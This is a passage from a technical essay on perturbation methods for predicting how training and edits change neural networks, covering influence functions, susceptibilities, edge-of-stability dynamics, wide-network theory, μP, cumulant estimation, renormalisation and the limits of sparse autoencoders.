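Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out which change in the model a damped influence function does approximate. Let θ_s be the weights at the end of training, whether or not it converged. The damped formula gives the first-order change in the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) + εℓ_z(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

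where Dᵢ measures how far the prediction for training example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. For squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared difference between the two. They call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens if someone starts from the finished model, changes the weight on one example, and penalises every other change in the predictions and in the weights.

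Bae and colleagues split the difference between an influence estimate and actual retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from random weights can reach a different minimum from training that continues from θ_s.
- Damping holds the weights near θ_s, and ordinary retraining does not.
- If training stopped early, continuing it changes the model even when nobody removes an example.
- The estimate is linear in ε.
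- LiSSA and similar methods solve the equation only approximately.

To compare the parts, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from several networks. In the neural networks, the first three parts were larger than the linearisation and solver errors. The table gives the correlation between the predicted change in test loss and three measured changes, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

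| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from θ_s | Proximal Bregman response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction could easily arise by chance, so most of the values in the two retraining columns are compatible with no relationship. The last column is much stronger evidence of a relationship, but LeNet's rank correlation there was only 0.52, so a few large effects may account for much of its 0.93 correlation.

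These results changed how an earlier failure was interpreted. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi had reported that how well influence functions matched retraining depended on the network's width and depth, the weight decay, how the Hessian was inverted, and the test example. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which gives flat directions some curvature. Bae and colleagues also found that more weight decay improved the match and that wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, but they saw no strong effect of depth. The linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples at once.

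"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" concludes that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. This is a good defence of using them to find mislabelled examples or to rank documents by their effect near the finished model. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on a particular document.

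The experiments included only one language model, a two-layer transformer. For that model, unfinished training was the largest source of mismatch between the predictions and the results of retraining. This matters because developers of large models usually stop training before convergence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply influence functions at large scale, to models with tens of billions of parameters. It aimed to predict the proximal Bregman response and used the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. At that scale, checking even 20 predictions by retraining from scratch would require 20 complete training runs.

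### Replacing the inverse with an average

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) describes a method that does not invert the Hessian. It uses many settings of the weights instead of one, and gives each setting w a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L is the average loss, n is the number of examples, and β is an adjustable factor. A larger nβ concentrates the probability on settings with low loss.

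Suppose a fraction h of the training data is replaced by another kind of text. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL is the average loss on the new text minus L. This multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nβhΔL), which is about 1 − nβhΔL for small h, before we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The average of any quantity φ therefore changes at the rate −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL). Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

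χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance is over weight settings under the original data, so calculating it doesn't require training on the new mixture. Physicists use the same identity, the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, to calculate a magnet's response to a weak field from how the magnet fluctuates without that field.

Suppose there are two equally likely settings, one with φ = 2 and ΔL = 0.1, and the other with φ = 1 and ΔL = −0.1. The covariance is 0.05, so χ = −0.05. If nβ = 30 and 1% of the data changes, the predicted change in the average of φ is 30 × 0.01 × (−0.05) = −0.015, which matches the true change to three decimal places. If all the data changes, the linear prediction is −1.5, but the true change is −0.498. A change of −1.5 is impossible because the average of φ starts at 1.5 and can't fall below 1.

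Elliott and Murfet show that nβχ approaches the ordinary influence function when H has an inverse and nβ is large. The covariance can still exist when H is singular. For example, settings near the curve ab = 1 can differ a lot in a but hardly at all in ab, and the covariance reflects both. If φ is the loss on a test question and the change in data is extra weight on one training example, the result is called a Bayesian influence function.

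### Sampling the nearby weights

In practice, researchers estimate the covariance with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from the trained weights w*, each step moves the weights by

−(s/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise

where s is the step size and also the variance of the noise for each weight. The gradient, computed on a small batch of text, pushes the weights towards lower loss. The term with γ pulls them back towards the trained model, so that the samples describe that model and not some distant one.

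The strength of the pull has to be chosen, just as damping does. In a quadratic valley, the pull has exactly the same effect as damping with λ = γ/(nβ). *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, equivalent to λ = 10. In a direction where the loss is flat, these settings let each weight wander by about 0.06. Sampling can capture the higher-order shape of the loss, which a damped inverse ignores, but the result still depends on the strength of the pull.

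Baker and colleagues studied a three-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. For each head, they defined φ as the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights varied. They then calculated how φ would respond to extra weight on individual tokens in their contexts, using 20,000 tokens sampled from each dataset. After they subtracted each head's average, a negative value meant that changes to the head that raised the overall loss also tended to make the token less likely. They took this as a sign that the head helped to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppressed the token.

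Principal component analysis, which finds shared patterns in such a table, showed that one pattern explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads contributed about equally to this pattern, which mainly reflected the boundaries between words. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%. In four independently trained models, it separated the induction circuit, the heads that jointly continue repeated text, from all the other heads.

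The agreement across four models makes an accident unlikely, even though the pattern was a small part of the variation. But earlier work had already identified the circuit by deleting heads, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known structure. Baker and colleagues expect this simple analysis to be insufficient for larger models, which learn more complicated patterns.

Baker and colleagues name sampling as their main limitation. Successive samples are correlated, and researchers don't understand well how the sampling settings affect the estimates. Each attention head also needs its own sampling run. Covering all 384 heads at a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Baker and colleagues see no major obstacle to applying the method to models with ten billion parameters.

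Another gap is that the formula describes an average over a probability distribution of weights, while a real training run produces one set of weights, which may not be a minimum. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge this. They also cite a proof that the estimates approach the theoretical susceptibilities, but it applies in the limit as nβ grows without bound and β shrinks to zero.

A more practical test runs the calculation in reverse, from a desired change in the model's internal structure to a change in the training data that would produce it. This requires dividing by the estimated response, which amplifies errors when the response is weak. If the true response is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.011, dividing 1 by the estimate gives 91 instead of 100. In the experiments that Elliott and Murfet describe, researchers used the calculation to choose which examples to emphasise, but they set the strength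 of the change separately. Success therefore supports the predicted direction of the response, but not its size.

The measure that Baker and colleagues used also depends on more than the slope and curvature of the loss. The gradient of the rise in loss is zero at the minimum, so the influence-function term vanishes. Elliott and Murfet calculate that the structure in the next term comes from the third derivatives of the loss when the Hessian is invertible. They read the patterns in the small transformer as direct evidence that these derivatives are not zero.

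### The edge of stability

Third derivatives also affect training's path. Gradient descent with step size η moves the weights by −η times the gradient. If the loss is quadratic with curvature S along some direction, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηS. When S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the weights diverge.

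Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that real networks reach this limit without diverging. They computed each gradient on the whole training set, and the largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. A quadratic approximation made at such a point therefore wrongly predicts that training will diverge.

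The two-weight loss behaves similarly when training starts just above the limit, which is 5 for η = 0.4. At a = 2.3 and b = 0.44, the output is 1.012 and the curvature across the valley, a² + b², is 5.48.

| Step | Error in output, quadratic approximation | Error in output, actual | a² + b² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 5.48 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 5.52 |
| 23 | −0.7 | −0.39 | 4.75 |
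| 40 | 13 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

At first, the quadratic approximation is accurate. Then the error becomes large enough for the third-order terms to matter, the curvature falls below 5, and the oscillation dies away.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained this mechanism in *Self-Stabilization*. Suppose the weights oscillate by a distance x on either side of the valley floor. The part of the gradient proportional to x changes sign at every step and averages to zero. The third-order part, ½x²∇S, has the same sign on both sides. Gradient descent moves against it, so the oscillation steadily pushes the weights towards lower curvature. In the two-weight example, an output error of r near the limit lowers a² + b² by about 2ηr² per step, averaged over the oscillation. The reduction is 0.0001 for an error of 0.012 and 0.07 for an error of 0.3.

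Adding third-order terms still leaves a rapid oscillation to follow step by step. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* by predicting the average path. With one unstable direction, the averaged weights obey

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where t counts steps and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. We can find σ² without simulating the oscillation, because it must be just large enough to stop S from rising above 2/η. This is a perturbation method with a better choice of variables, since the average path is smooth even though the weights are not. But the theory covers training on the whole dataset at every step. Developers train language models on a different random batch each time, which adds noise that these equations leave out.

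### Small changes partway through pretraining

We can't use an average path to predict which of many possible models a particular run will produce. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu and colleagues tested how far apart two nearly identical runs can end up. In their experiment, mentioned in the first section, a tiny weight change altered 35.7% of a model's top tokens after 200 more steps.

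The model had 77 million parameters and trained for 5,000 steps. At chosen checkpoints, the researchers copied the model, moved the copy's weights in a random direction by 0.00001 of the weight vector's length, and trained both versions on the same batches in the same order. The 35.7% figure comes from step 2,000. The perturbation also changed 16.2% of answers on multiple-choice benchmarks, and only 0.8% of texts generated by always picking the most likely token stayed identical.

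The average loss on held-out text barely changed because many of the altered predictions only swapped one token for another that was almost equally likely.

A change of the same size had far less effect at step 4,000 than at step 2,000. After 1,000 further steps, the copies made at step 4,000 disagreed on 1% to 1.5% of top tokens, compared with about 27% for those made at step 2,000. The distance between the copies' weights was below 1.5% of the weights' length for the step 4,000 copies and about 39% for the step 2,000 copies, so the original change at step 2,000 had grown by a factor of nearly 40,000.

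Derivatives describe each training step well enough. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so a small change affects the weights and both averages. Liu and colleagues derived exact first-order rules for how a change passes between them at each step, using one Hessian-vector product. Disturbing either average made later updates diverge about as much as disturbing the weights by a similar relative amount.

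These rules are hard to apply over hundreds of steps. When Liu and colleagues varied the initial weight change from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ of the weights' length, the distance between the copies after 200 steps hardly changed, whereas a proportional response would have grown 100-fold. So at the sensitive checkpoint, the linear range over 200 steps must end below 10⁻⁶. The relative spacing of 32-bit numbers is about 10⁻⁷, so the estimate fails for changes not much larger than rounding error.

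They therefore used the first-order rules only to score each checkpoint's sensitivity. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with how far the copies' later updates separated. The correlation was 0.98 for the learning rate, the step size that developers set in advance, and 0.22 for an estimate of curvature. In a test across three training runs, adding the score to simple measures such as the learning rate did not consistently improve predictions.

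The score was more useful for deciding when to intervene. Making Adam's updates smaller and steadier during high-scoring periods reduced the disagreement at step 2,000 from 35.7% to 0.83%, though the final validation loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03. Choosing the periods by gradient size instead led to similar disagreement on top tokens, 0.76%, but preserved fewer complete texts.

Liu and colleagues also continued training OLMo-1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Small changes altered an average of 2.3% of its top tokens after both 200 and 1,000 steps. That is much less than in the sensitive case above, but about a third of the generated texts still differed. The peak learning rate was 40 times lower than for the small model, which may explain much of the gap. The data, model size and stage of training also differed, so the result can't show whether larger models are generally more stable.

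This sensitivity also makes predictions about training data harder to check. Removing a document changes one update slightly. If later training amplifies that change, the results from a single retrained model will include both the document's own effect and differences that almost any small disturbance could have caused. Averaging over many runs with different random seeds would separate the two. Suppose removing a document raises the loss on a question by 0.01 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.005 would take 200 runs with the document and 200 without it.

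## Expanding around a network that can be solved: the wide-network approach

Another kind of perturbation theory also starts by averaging over random seeds. It expands around an infinitely wide network with random weights rather than around a trained model, where width is the number of neurons in each layer. Theorists can calculate the distribution of this network's outputs by hand, then add corrections in powers of one over the width.

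### Why wide random networks are Gaussian

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n neurons. Neuron i multiplies the input vector x by random weights wᵢ and applies a ReLU, which gives hᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x). The output is

z = (v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ) / √n

where each vᵢ is another random Gaussian weight with mean 0 and variance 1. For a fixed input, the output's distribution over the random weights is close to Gaussian when n is large, for the following reasons.

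1. wᵢ·x is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is also Gaussian. We can scale the weights so that its variance is 1.
2. The ReLU sets half of these values to zero, so hᵢ² averages 1/2.
3. Each product vᵢhᵢ therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/2.
4. Different neurons have independent weights, so the variances add up to n/2. Dividing by √n makes the variance of the output 1/2 at any width.
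5. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms like these approaches a Gaussian.

By the same argument, the outputs for two inputs x and x′ are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance is the average of hᵢ(x)hᵢ(x′). These covariances, one number for each pair of inputs, completely describe the infinitely wide network.

At finite width, the first correction multiplies the Gaussian density by

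1 + (5/8n)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3)

with z now measured in standard deviations. For n = 100, this raises the density at the centre by about 2% and doubles it four standard deviations out. A correction as large as the leading term is not reliable, so a width that is ample for typical outputs can be too small for rare ones.

### Depth over width

Neurons in the later layers of a deep network share their inputs, so they are not independent. If the first layer's activations happen to be large, every neuron in the second layer receives a large input. In a deep ReLU network with n neurons per layer, the weights can be scaled to keep the mean square of the activations constant on average. Each layer still multiplies that mean square by a random factor with a variance of about 5/n, and over L layers the relative variance grows to about 5L/n.

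More generally, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin find in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that the size of the corrections depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n. When the ratio is close to zero, the infinite-width description is reasonably accurate. When it is small but not negligible, adding the first correction is enough. When it is much larger than 1, networks with different random weights behave so differently that no simple description covers them. In the ReLU example, the relative variance is already about 147 when L = n.

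GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its ratio of depth to width is about 0.008. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* argues that most practical networks have small ratios, so the first correction should describe them well. But the correction also depends on the coefficient multiplying the ratio, which can be large. In a plain ReLU network of GPT-3's depth and width, 5L/n is 0.04, so the mean square of the last layer's activations would typically vary by about 20% from one set of random weights to another. The book also finds that residual connections, which GPT-3 has, make larger ratios manageable.

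The theory's other assumptions are harder to satisfy. It starts from independent random weights, which a model has only before training. The book works mainly with multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, and it doesn't print its experimental checks. Greenspan and Vaintrob note in the comments on their forum post *Renormalization Redux* that such theories also usually assume the width is large compared with the number of training examples, whereas language models train on billions or trillions of tokens.

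### The neural tangent kernel

We can describe training by writing the trained network's output as a Taylor series in the change in its weights from their random starting values. As the width goes to infinity under the usual scaling, the terms with second and higher derivatives vanish. The linearised model that approximates some fine-tuning then describes all of training exactly.

The neural tangent kernel, the set of products of Jacobians that governs the linearised model, stays fixed in this limit. Jacot and colleagues introduced the idea in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), they proved that, up to any fixed training time, the kernel of an ordinary layered network converges to one that depends only on the number of layers. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this result is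 attractive because training, normally a non-convex problem, becomes convex in the limit, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The main defect of this approach is that the network's internal features do not change. For example, suppose a network's output for an input of 1 is (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)/√n, where every weight is 1 or −1 and the products cancel, so the output starts at 0. A single gradient step can raise the output to 1 by moving each weight by 0.05 when n = 100, or by only 0.005 when n = 10,000. The wider network needs smaller weight changes because more weights contribute to the output, so each hidden neuron barely changes. At infinite width, the hidden layer stays in its random initial state.

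In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) call this a fatal weakness in a model of practical networks. They tested it on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In networks that could learn features, cities and states separated into two groups as the width increased.

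Adding the first correction in 1/n brings back some feature learning. This correction requires the second and third derivatives of the output, and the result then depends on the training algorithm, as it does in real networks. But the expansion treats the change in features as small, which is doubtful for a language model, whose features start out random and end up representing words and concepts.

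### Letting the features change

Another solution is to divide the output by n instead of √n and multiply the learning rate by n to compensate. The weights then move by the same amount at any width. The table shows the effect of raising the output from 0 to 1 in the example above. The last column gives the average of a² + b², which determines the kernel.

| Output divided by | Width | Movement of each weight | Average of a² + b², before and after |
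| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √n | 100 | 0.05 | 2 and 2.005 |
| √n | 10,000 | 0.005 | 2 and 2.00005 |
| n | 100 | 0.5 | 2 and 2.5 |
| n | 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 and 2.5 |

Yang and Hu proved that, across a broad family of scalings for multilayer perceptrons, any scaling whose training neither diverges nor stalls has either a limit in which features change or a kernel limit, but not both. PyTorch's default scaling needs a learning rate proportional to 1/width to stay stable, which gives it a kernel limit. This result applies only to the infinite-width limit, and networks of ordinary width with default settings do learn features. The scaling that lets every layer change as much as possible while keeping training stable is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

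*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compared several scalings in three-layer perceptrons. Standard scaling left the features close to their starting values. Another scaling changed them but made them less diverse as the width increased. Only μP both changed the features and kept them diverse.

But the starting case is then hard to solve. A formula gives the result of training in the kernel limit, but in a feature-learning limit the distribution of the activations changes with every step, and the next step depends on the new distribution. Theorists therefore have to follow the whole of training. Yang and Hu did this exactly for Word2Vec and for learning to recognise characters from a few examples. The infinite networks did better than both the kernel limit and networks of finite width.

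For a transformer, the equations involve a table with an entry for every pair of items, where each item is a token in a particular text at a particular training step. Even 100 steps on 100 texts of 100 tokens would give 10⁶ items, and so 10¹² entries per layer. A computer might solve such equations for a small case, but finding x₀ would then require another large numerical calculation, and any correction in 1/n would require a further one.

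### Transformers

In *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023) calculated how signals and gradients pass through a wide transformer before training. They left out the finite-width corrections, which they said would have made their paper four times as long. Their results therefore cover the solvable starting case but not the perturbation series around it.

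They used this calculation to work out how initial weights and learning rates should depend on width, then tested the recommendations. An image classifier with 86 million parameters became more accurate and had fewer sudden jumps during training. They traced the improvement to one change, a learning rate roughly 1,000 times higher for the parameters that encode each image patch's position. They described the results for language models as "slightly more mixed". Of the four scalings they tried on images, μP gave the worst accuracy and a hybrid of μP and the kernel scaling gave the best. They trained the image models at a single width, so this comparison doesn't test how well the scalings carry over from small models to large ones.

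*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended both the kernel and the feature-learning limits to adaptive optimisers such as Adam and to other architectures. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) then worked out several feature-learning limits for transformers. A transformer can grow wider in two ways, by adding attention heads or by giving each head longer vectors. GPT-3's width of 12,288 comes from 96 heads with 128 numbers each, so an expansion in one over the head size has a parameter of 1/128, which is much larger than 1/12,288.

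Bordelon and colleagues found that when the head size goes to infinity, all heads in a layer learn the same thing, so the layer acts like a single head. They confirmed the trend in image transformers with 16 heads. With the μP rule, which divides attention scores by the head size N, the variance between heads fell as 1/N². With the usual rule, which divides by √N, the heads stayed different. Heads in the same layer of a language model often do different jobs, so this limit is a poor starting point. If the number of heads goes to infinity and their size stays fixed, the heads still behave differently from one another, and the model's outputs still become predictable.

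The most useful prediction for real models is how the highest stable learning rate changes with width. Under standard scaling, it should be inversely proportional to width, so a model 32 times wider needs a rate 32 times lower. Under μP, it should stay the same. Yang and Hu confirmed both predictions on a small image classifier. Later work that Bordelon and colleagues cite found that μP also helps the best settings carry over between transformers with different head sizes. Developers can then tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one that would be too expensive to tune directly. *Don't be lazy* (2025) proposes a scaling called CompleteP for training deep transformers efficiently.

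Successful transfer is only weak evidence for a particular limit. In the tests by Bordelon and colleagues, good settings carried over about equally well with the μP rule and the √N rule, although they proved that only the μP rule has a stable limit under ordinary gradient descent. Their theory also assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with the model. Knowing a learning rate that suits every width does not let us predict how a trained model will respond to edits to its prompt or weights.

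### Estimating a particular network's average output

Wu and colleagues, whose method outperformed sampling on random multilayer perceptrons, used the Gaussian starting point for a different question. They held one network's weights fixed and averaged over random inputs, which is closer to the problem for language models.

The method tracks cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, through the network layer by layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

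1. Start with Gaussian inputs, whose means and covariances are known.
2. At each weight matrix, convert the cumulants of its inputs into those of its outputs. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each non-linear function, approximate the function with polynomials suited to Gaussian averages, and use them to estimate the new cumulants up to a chosen order K.
4. At the output, report the mean.

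Suppose a neuron applies a ReLU to h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the ReLUs of two independent standard Gaussian inputs. Treating h₁ − h₂ as Gaussian gives a mean output of 0.329, but the true mean is 0.282. Including the fourth-order cumulant improves the estimate to 0.313. If the neuron instead adds 50 such inputs and subtracts 50 others, the simple Gaussian estimate is off by only about 0.1%. The method therefore becomes more accurate as networks get wider.

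The series works because different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, by roughly 1/√n. A neuron's correlation with itself is not small, so Wu and colleagues handle the self-correlation terms separately. When they removed this separate handling and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank with width.

They proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they tested the method on ReLUs. At width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling when K = 4. This fits their conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)^K, again a power of depth over width.

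*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary from the team's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that with four hidden layers the method sometimes needed less than 1/100 of the arithmetic operations for the same error. The method often took longer to run, however, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

For events with a probability near two in a million, the method's estimates were within 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no instances of the event.

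But all of these networks had random weights. ARC expects training to make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would have to identify which ones to track. Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1, and the third output is always the product of the first two, which are independent. Every pair is uncorrelated, so a Gaussian approximation treats all three as independent, although any two determine the third. The dependence shows up only in the third-order cumulant. A layer as wide as GPT-3's residual stream has about 3 × 10¹¹ distinct third-order cumulants, and training could make any of them large.

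ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice about which cumulants matter and to update that advice at each training step. One idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. Wu and colleagues also tried training a small network by following the gradient of their own estimate. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because their guarantees apply only to random weights. Language models would add further problems because they contain attention and because their input is text, whose distribution has no formula like the Gaussian one the calculation starts from.

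### Renormalisation

Renormalisation helps physicists study systems with too many interacting parts to follow individually. It replaces a detailed description with a coarser one and adjusts its parameters to give the right large-scale results. For example, in a long row of magnets that each point up or down, a coupling K sets how strongly neighbours tend to point the same way. If we average over every second magnet, the remaining ones behave like a row with a new coupling K′, given by tanh K′ = tanh² K. Starting from K = 1, repeating this step gives 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. Physicists call a coupling "irrelevant" if it shrinks like this, because it can be ignored at large scales, and "relevant" if it grows.

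In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman, Vaintrob and colleagues (2026) propose applying this framework to neural networks. They argue that natural data has structure at many scales, and that current tools offer no principled way to choose between them. For example, a small sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features, may find a single feature for scientists, while a larger one may split it into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A good renormalisation scheme would identify which details affect the behaviour of interest and bound how much the discarded ones could change it. A perturbation expansion could then use a few relevant variables instead of billions of weights.

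This is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. In some experiments on MNIST, a renormalised description predicted a network's behaviour better than the kernel limit did. Greenspan and Vaintrob describe these experiments in *Renormalization Redux* but doubt that they will scale, because simple methods based on correlations can already learn MNIST.

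A field theorist objected in a reply to that post that it never named a regulator, the rule that specifies which details to remove. In particle physics, this might be a limit on momentum. The post had discussed 1/width and depth/width, but the field theorist said these might only measure the size of terms in an expansion. Greenspan and Vaintrob answered that depth/width is one possible cutoff and the resolution of the data is another, and that the relationship between them is unclear.

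The later paper partly accepts the objection. Greenspan and colleagues write that width is a control parameter that helps determine what kind of network one has, not a scale along which to remove detail. For image generators that remove noise step by step, the noise level is a natural scale. For language models, they list several candidates, including context length and the main patterns of correlation between activations, and expect that the right scale may combine several. Without an agreed scale, nobody can say which features of a language model are irrelevant.

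Another reply asked whether the approach assumes that a network is much the same throughout. The commenter imagined chemical measurements taken from every part of a tiger and then scrambled. A theory of averages might recover the tiger's overall temperature but not distinguish its liver from its muscles. Greenspan and Vaintrob replied that they did not want to assume uniformity. They compared a network to a metal with impurities, where physicists can describe the nearest impurities one by one and treat the distant ones as background. In a network, the nearby impurities would be a few specific circuits, and a nearly Gaussian theory would describe everything else. They conceded that Gaussian models capture only correlations, so most of what a model has learned would have to be in the circuits. Finding those circuits is the hardest part of the problem, and it would require other methods.

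Another objection is that we can't tell from a network's internals what counts as noise. If a model wanders off topic and then returns, its token probabilities change a great deal, though the user may not care. The commenter also pointed out that choosing a token is not a smooth step, and concluded that we would need to know which real-world effects matter before deciding what to discard. Physicists studying the row of magnets know in advance that they want the large-scale magnetisation, but for a language model somebody has to choose the quantity first.

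## From a predicted number to a predicted behaviour: what interpretability can and cannot supply

Perturbation theory can estimate how far a change will move a logit or a loss. People who deploy language models usually want to predict behaviour, such as whether a round of fine-tuning will make a model less honest or make it lose a skill. Even a perfect estimate of a logit may not be enough to predict this. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit for "Yes" by 0.5 on every yes-or-no question. The model will then give more false answers when the true answer is no, and more true answers when it is yes.

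To connect the two, we can write the behaviour as a score B that depends on a few internal variables z. If the weights change by Δθ, then to first order

ΔB ≈ (∂B/∂z)(∂z/∂θ)Δθ

Automatic differentiation can compute ∂z/∂θ for any smooth quantity z that somebody writes down. Interpretability would have to supply z, a definition of the behaviour B that a test can measure, and some reason to believe that z still means the same thing and affects B in the same way after the change.

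Suppose an honesty score falls by 4 points for each unit that the activations move along some direction, and fine-tuning will move them by 0.5 units. The forecast is a loss of 2 points. If fine-tuning also changes a variable that the forecast omits, and this lowers the score by another 10 points, the true loss is 12 points, six times the forecast, even though every derivative in the forecast was correct.

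Variables can also change their roles. Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which researchers switched off part of a model and other components took over its function. Researchers have also found models with several independent groups of components that do the same thing. If either of two groups can do a task alone, the model loses the skill only when both are switched off. A measurement of one group's importance therefore holds only while the other is intact.

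### Sparse autoencoders as a source of variables

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + b

Each d is a learned direction and b is a constant vector. Each z, called a latent, gives the strength of its direction and is zero for most inputs. Researchers look at the texts that make a latent large and give it a label, such as "legal terminology".

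If the latents were the right variables, second-order estimates would be much easier. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token. In one setting, about 160 latents were active at a time, which gives 12,720 pairs, compared with 2.7 million pairs of numbers in the residual stream. But a change to the model can also switch on some of the other 73,568 latents. A linear estimate cannot predict this, because a latent below its threshold has a derivative of zero.

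The rewritten activation also differs from the original. Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. At 0.85, the error is typically 39% as long as the activation's distance from the average, since √0.15 is 0.39. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) substituted such copies for GPT-4's activations, using an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The loss rose to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. An error that large can hide the small effects that perturbation theory is supposed to predict.

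An autoencoder that copies its input well has not necessarily found the right variables either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in a 100-dimensional space by adding up a random selection, averaging 20, from 3,200 known directions. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations and counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

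When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions; one of them found only 3. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for each input, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, explained variance was 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common, which are little help to anyone worried about rare behaviour.

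Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they held at or near random values.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
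| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the random versions was only partly random, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. A direction can then still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore have put substantial real information into these directions, so the versions with completely fixed parts are a cleaner test. The results establish that the usual scores are not enough to validate a set of variables, which is a weaker claim than that the variables are meaningless.

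The variables also change from one autoencoder training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, and only about 30% of the features matched. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can function well without reproducible features. A forecast expressed in these features would partly depend on the autoencoder's random seed, which has nothing to do with the language model.

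### Circuit tracing and its frozen parts

Even with reliable variables, we would still need the derivatives that connect them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to get both for a single prompt.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream at each layer, turns it into sparse features, and uses them to imitate the outputs of that layer's feed-forward block and later ones.
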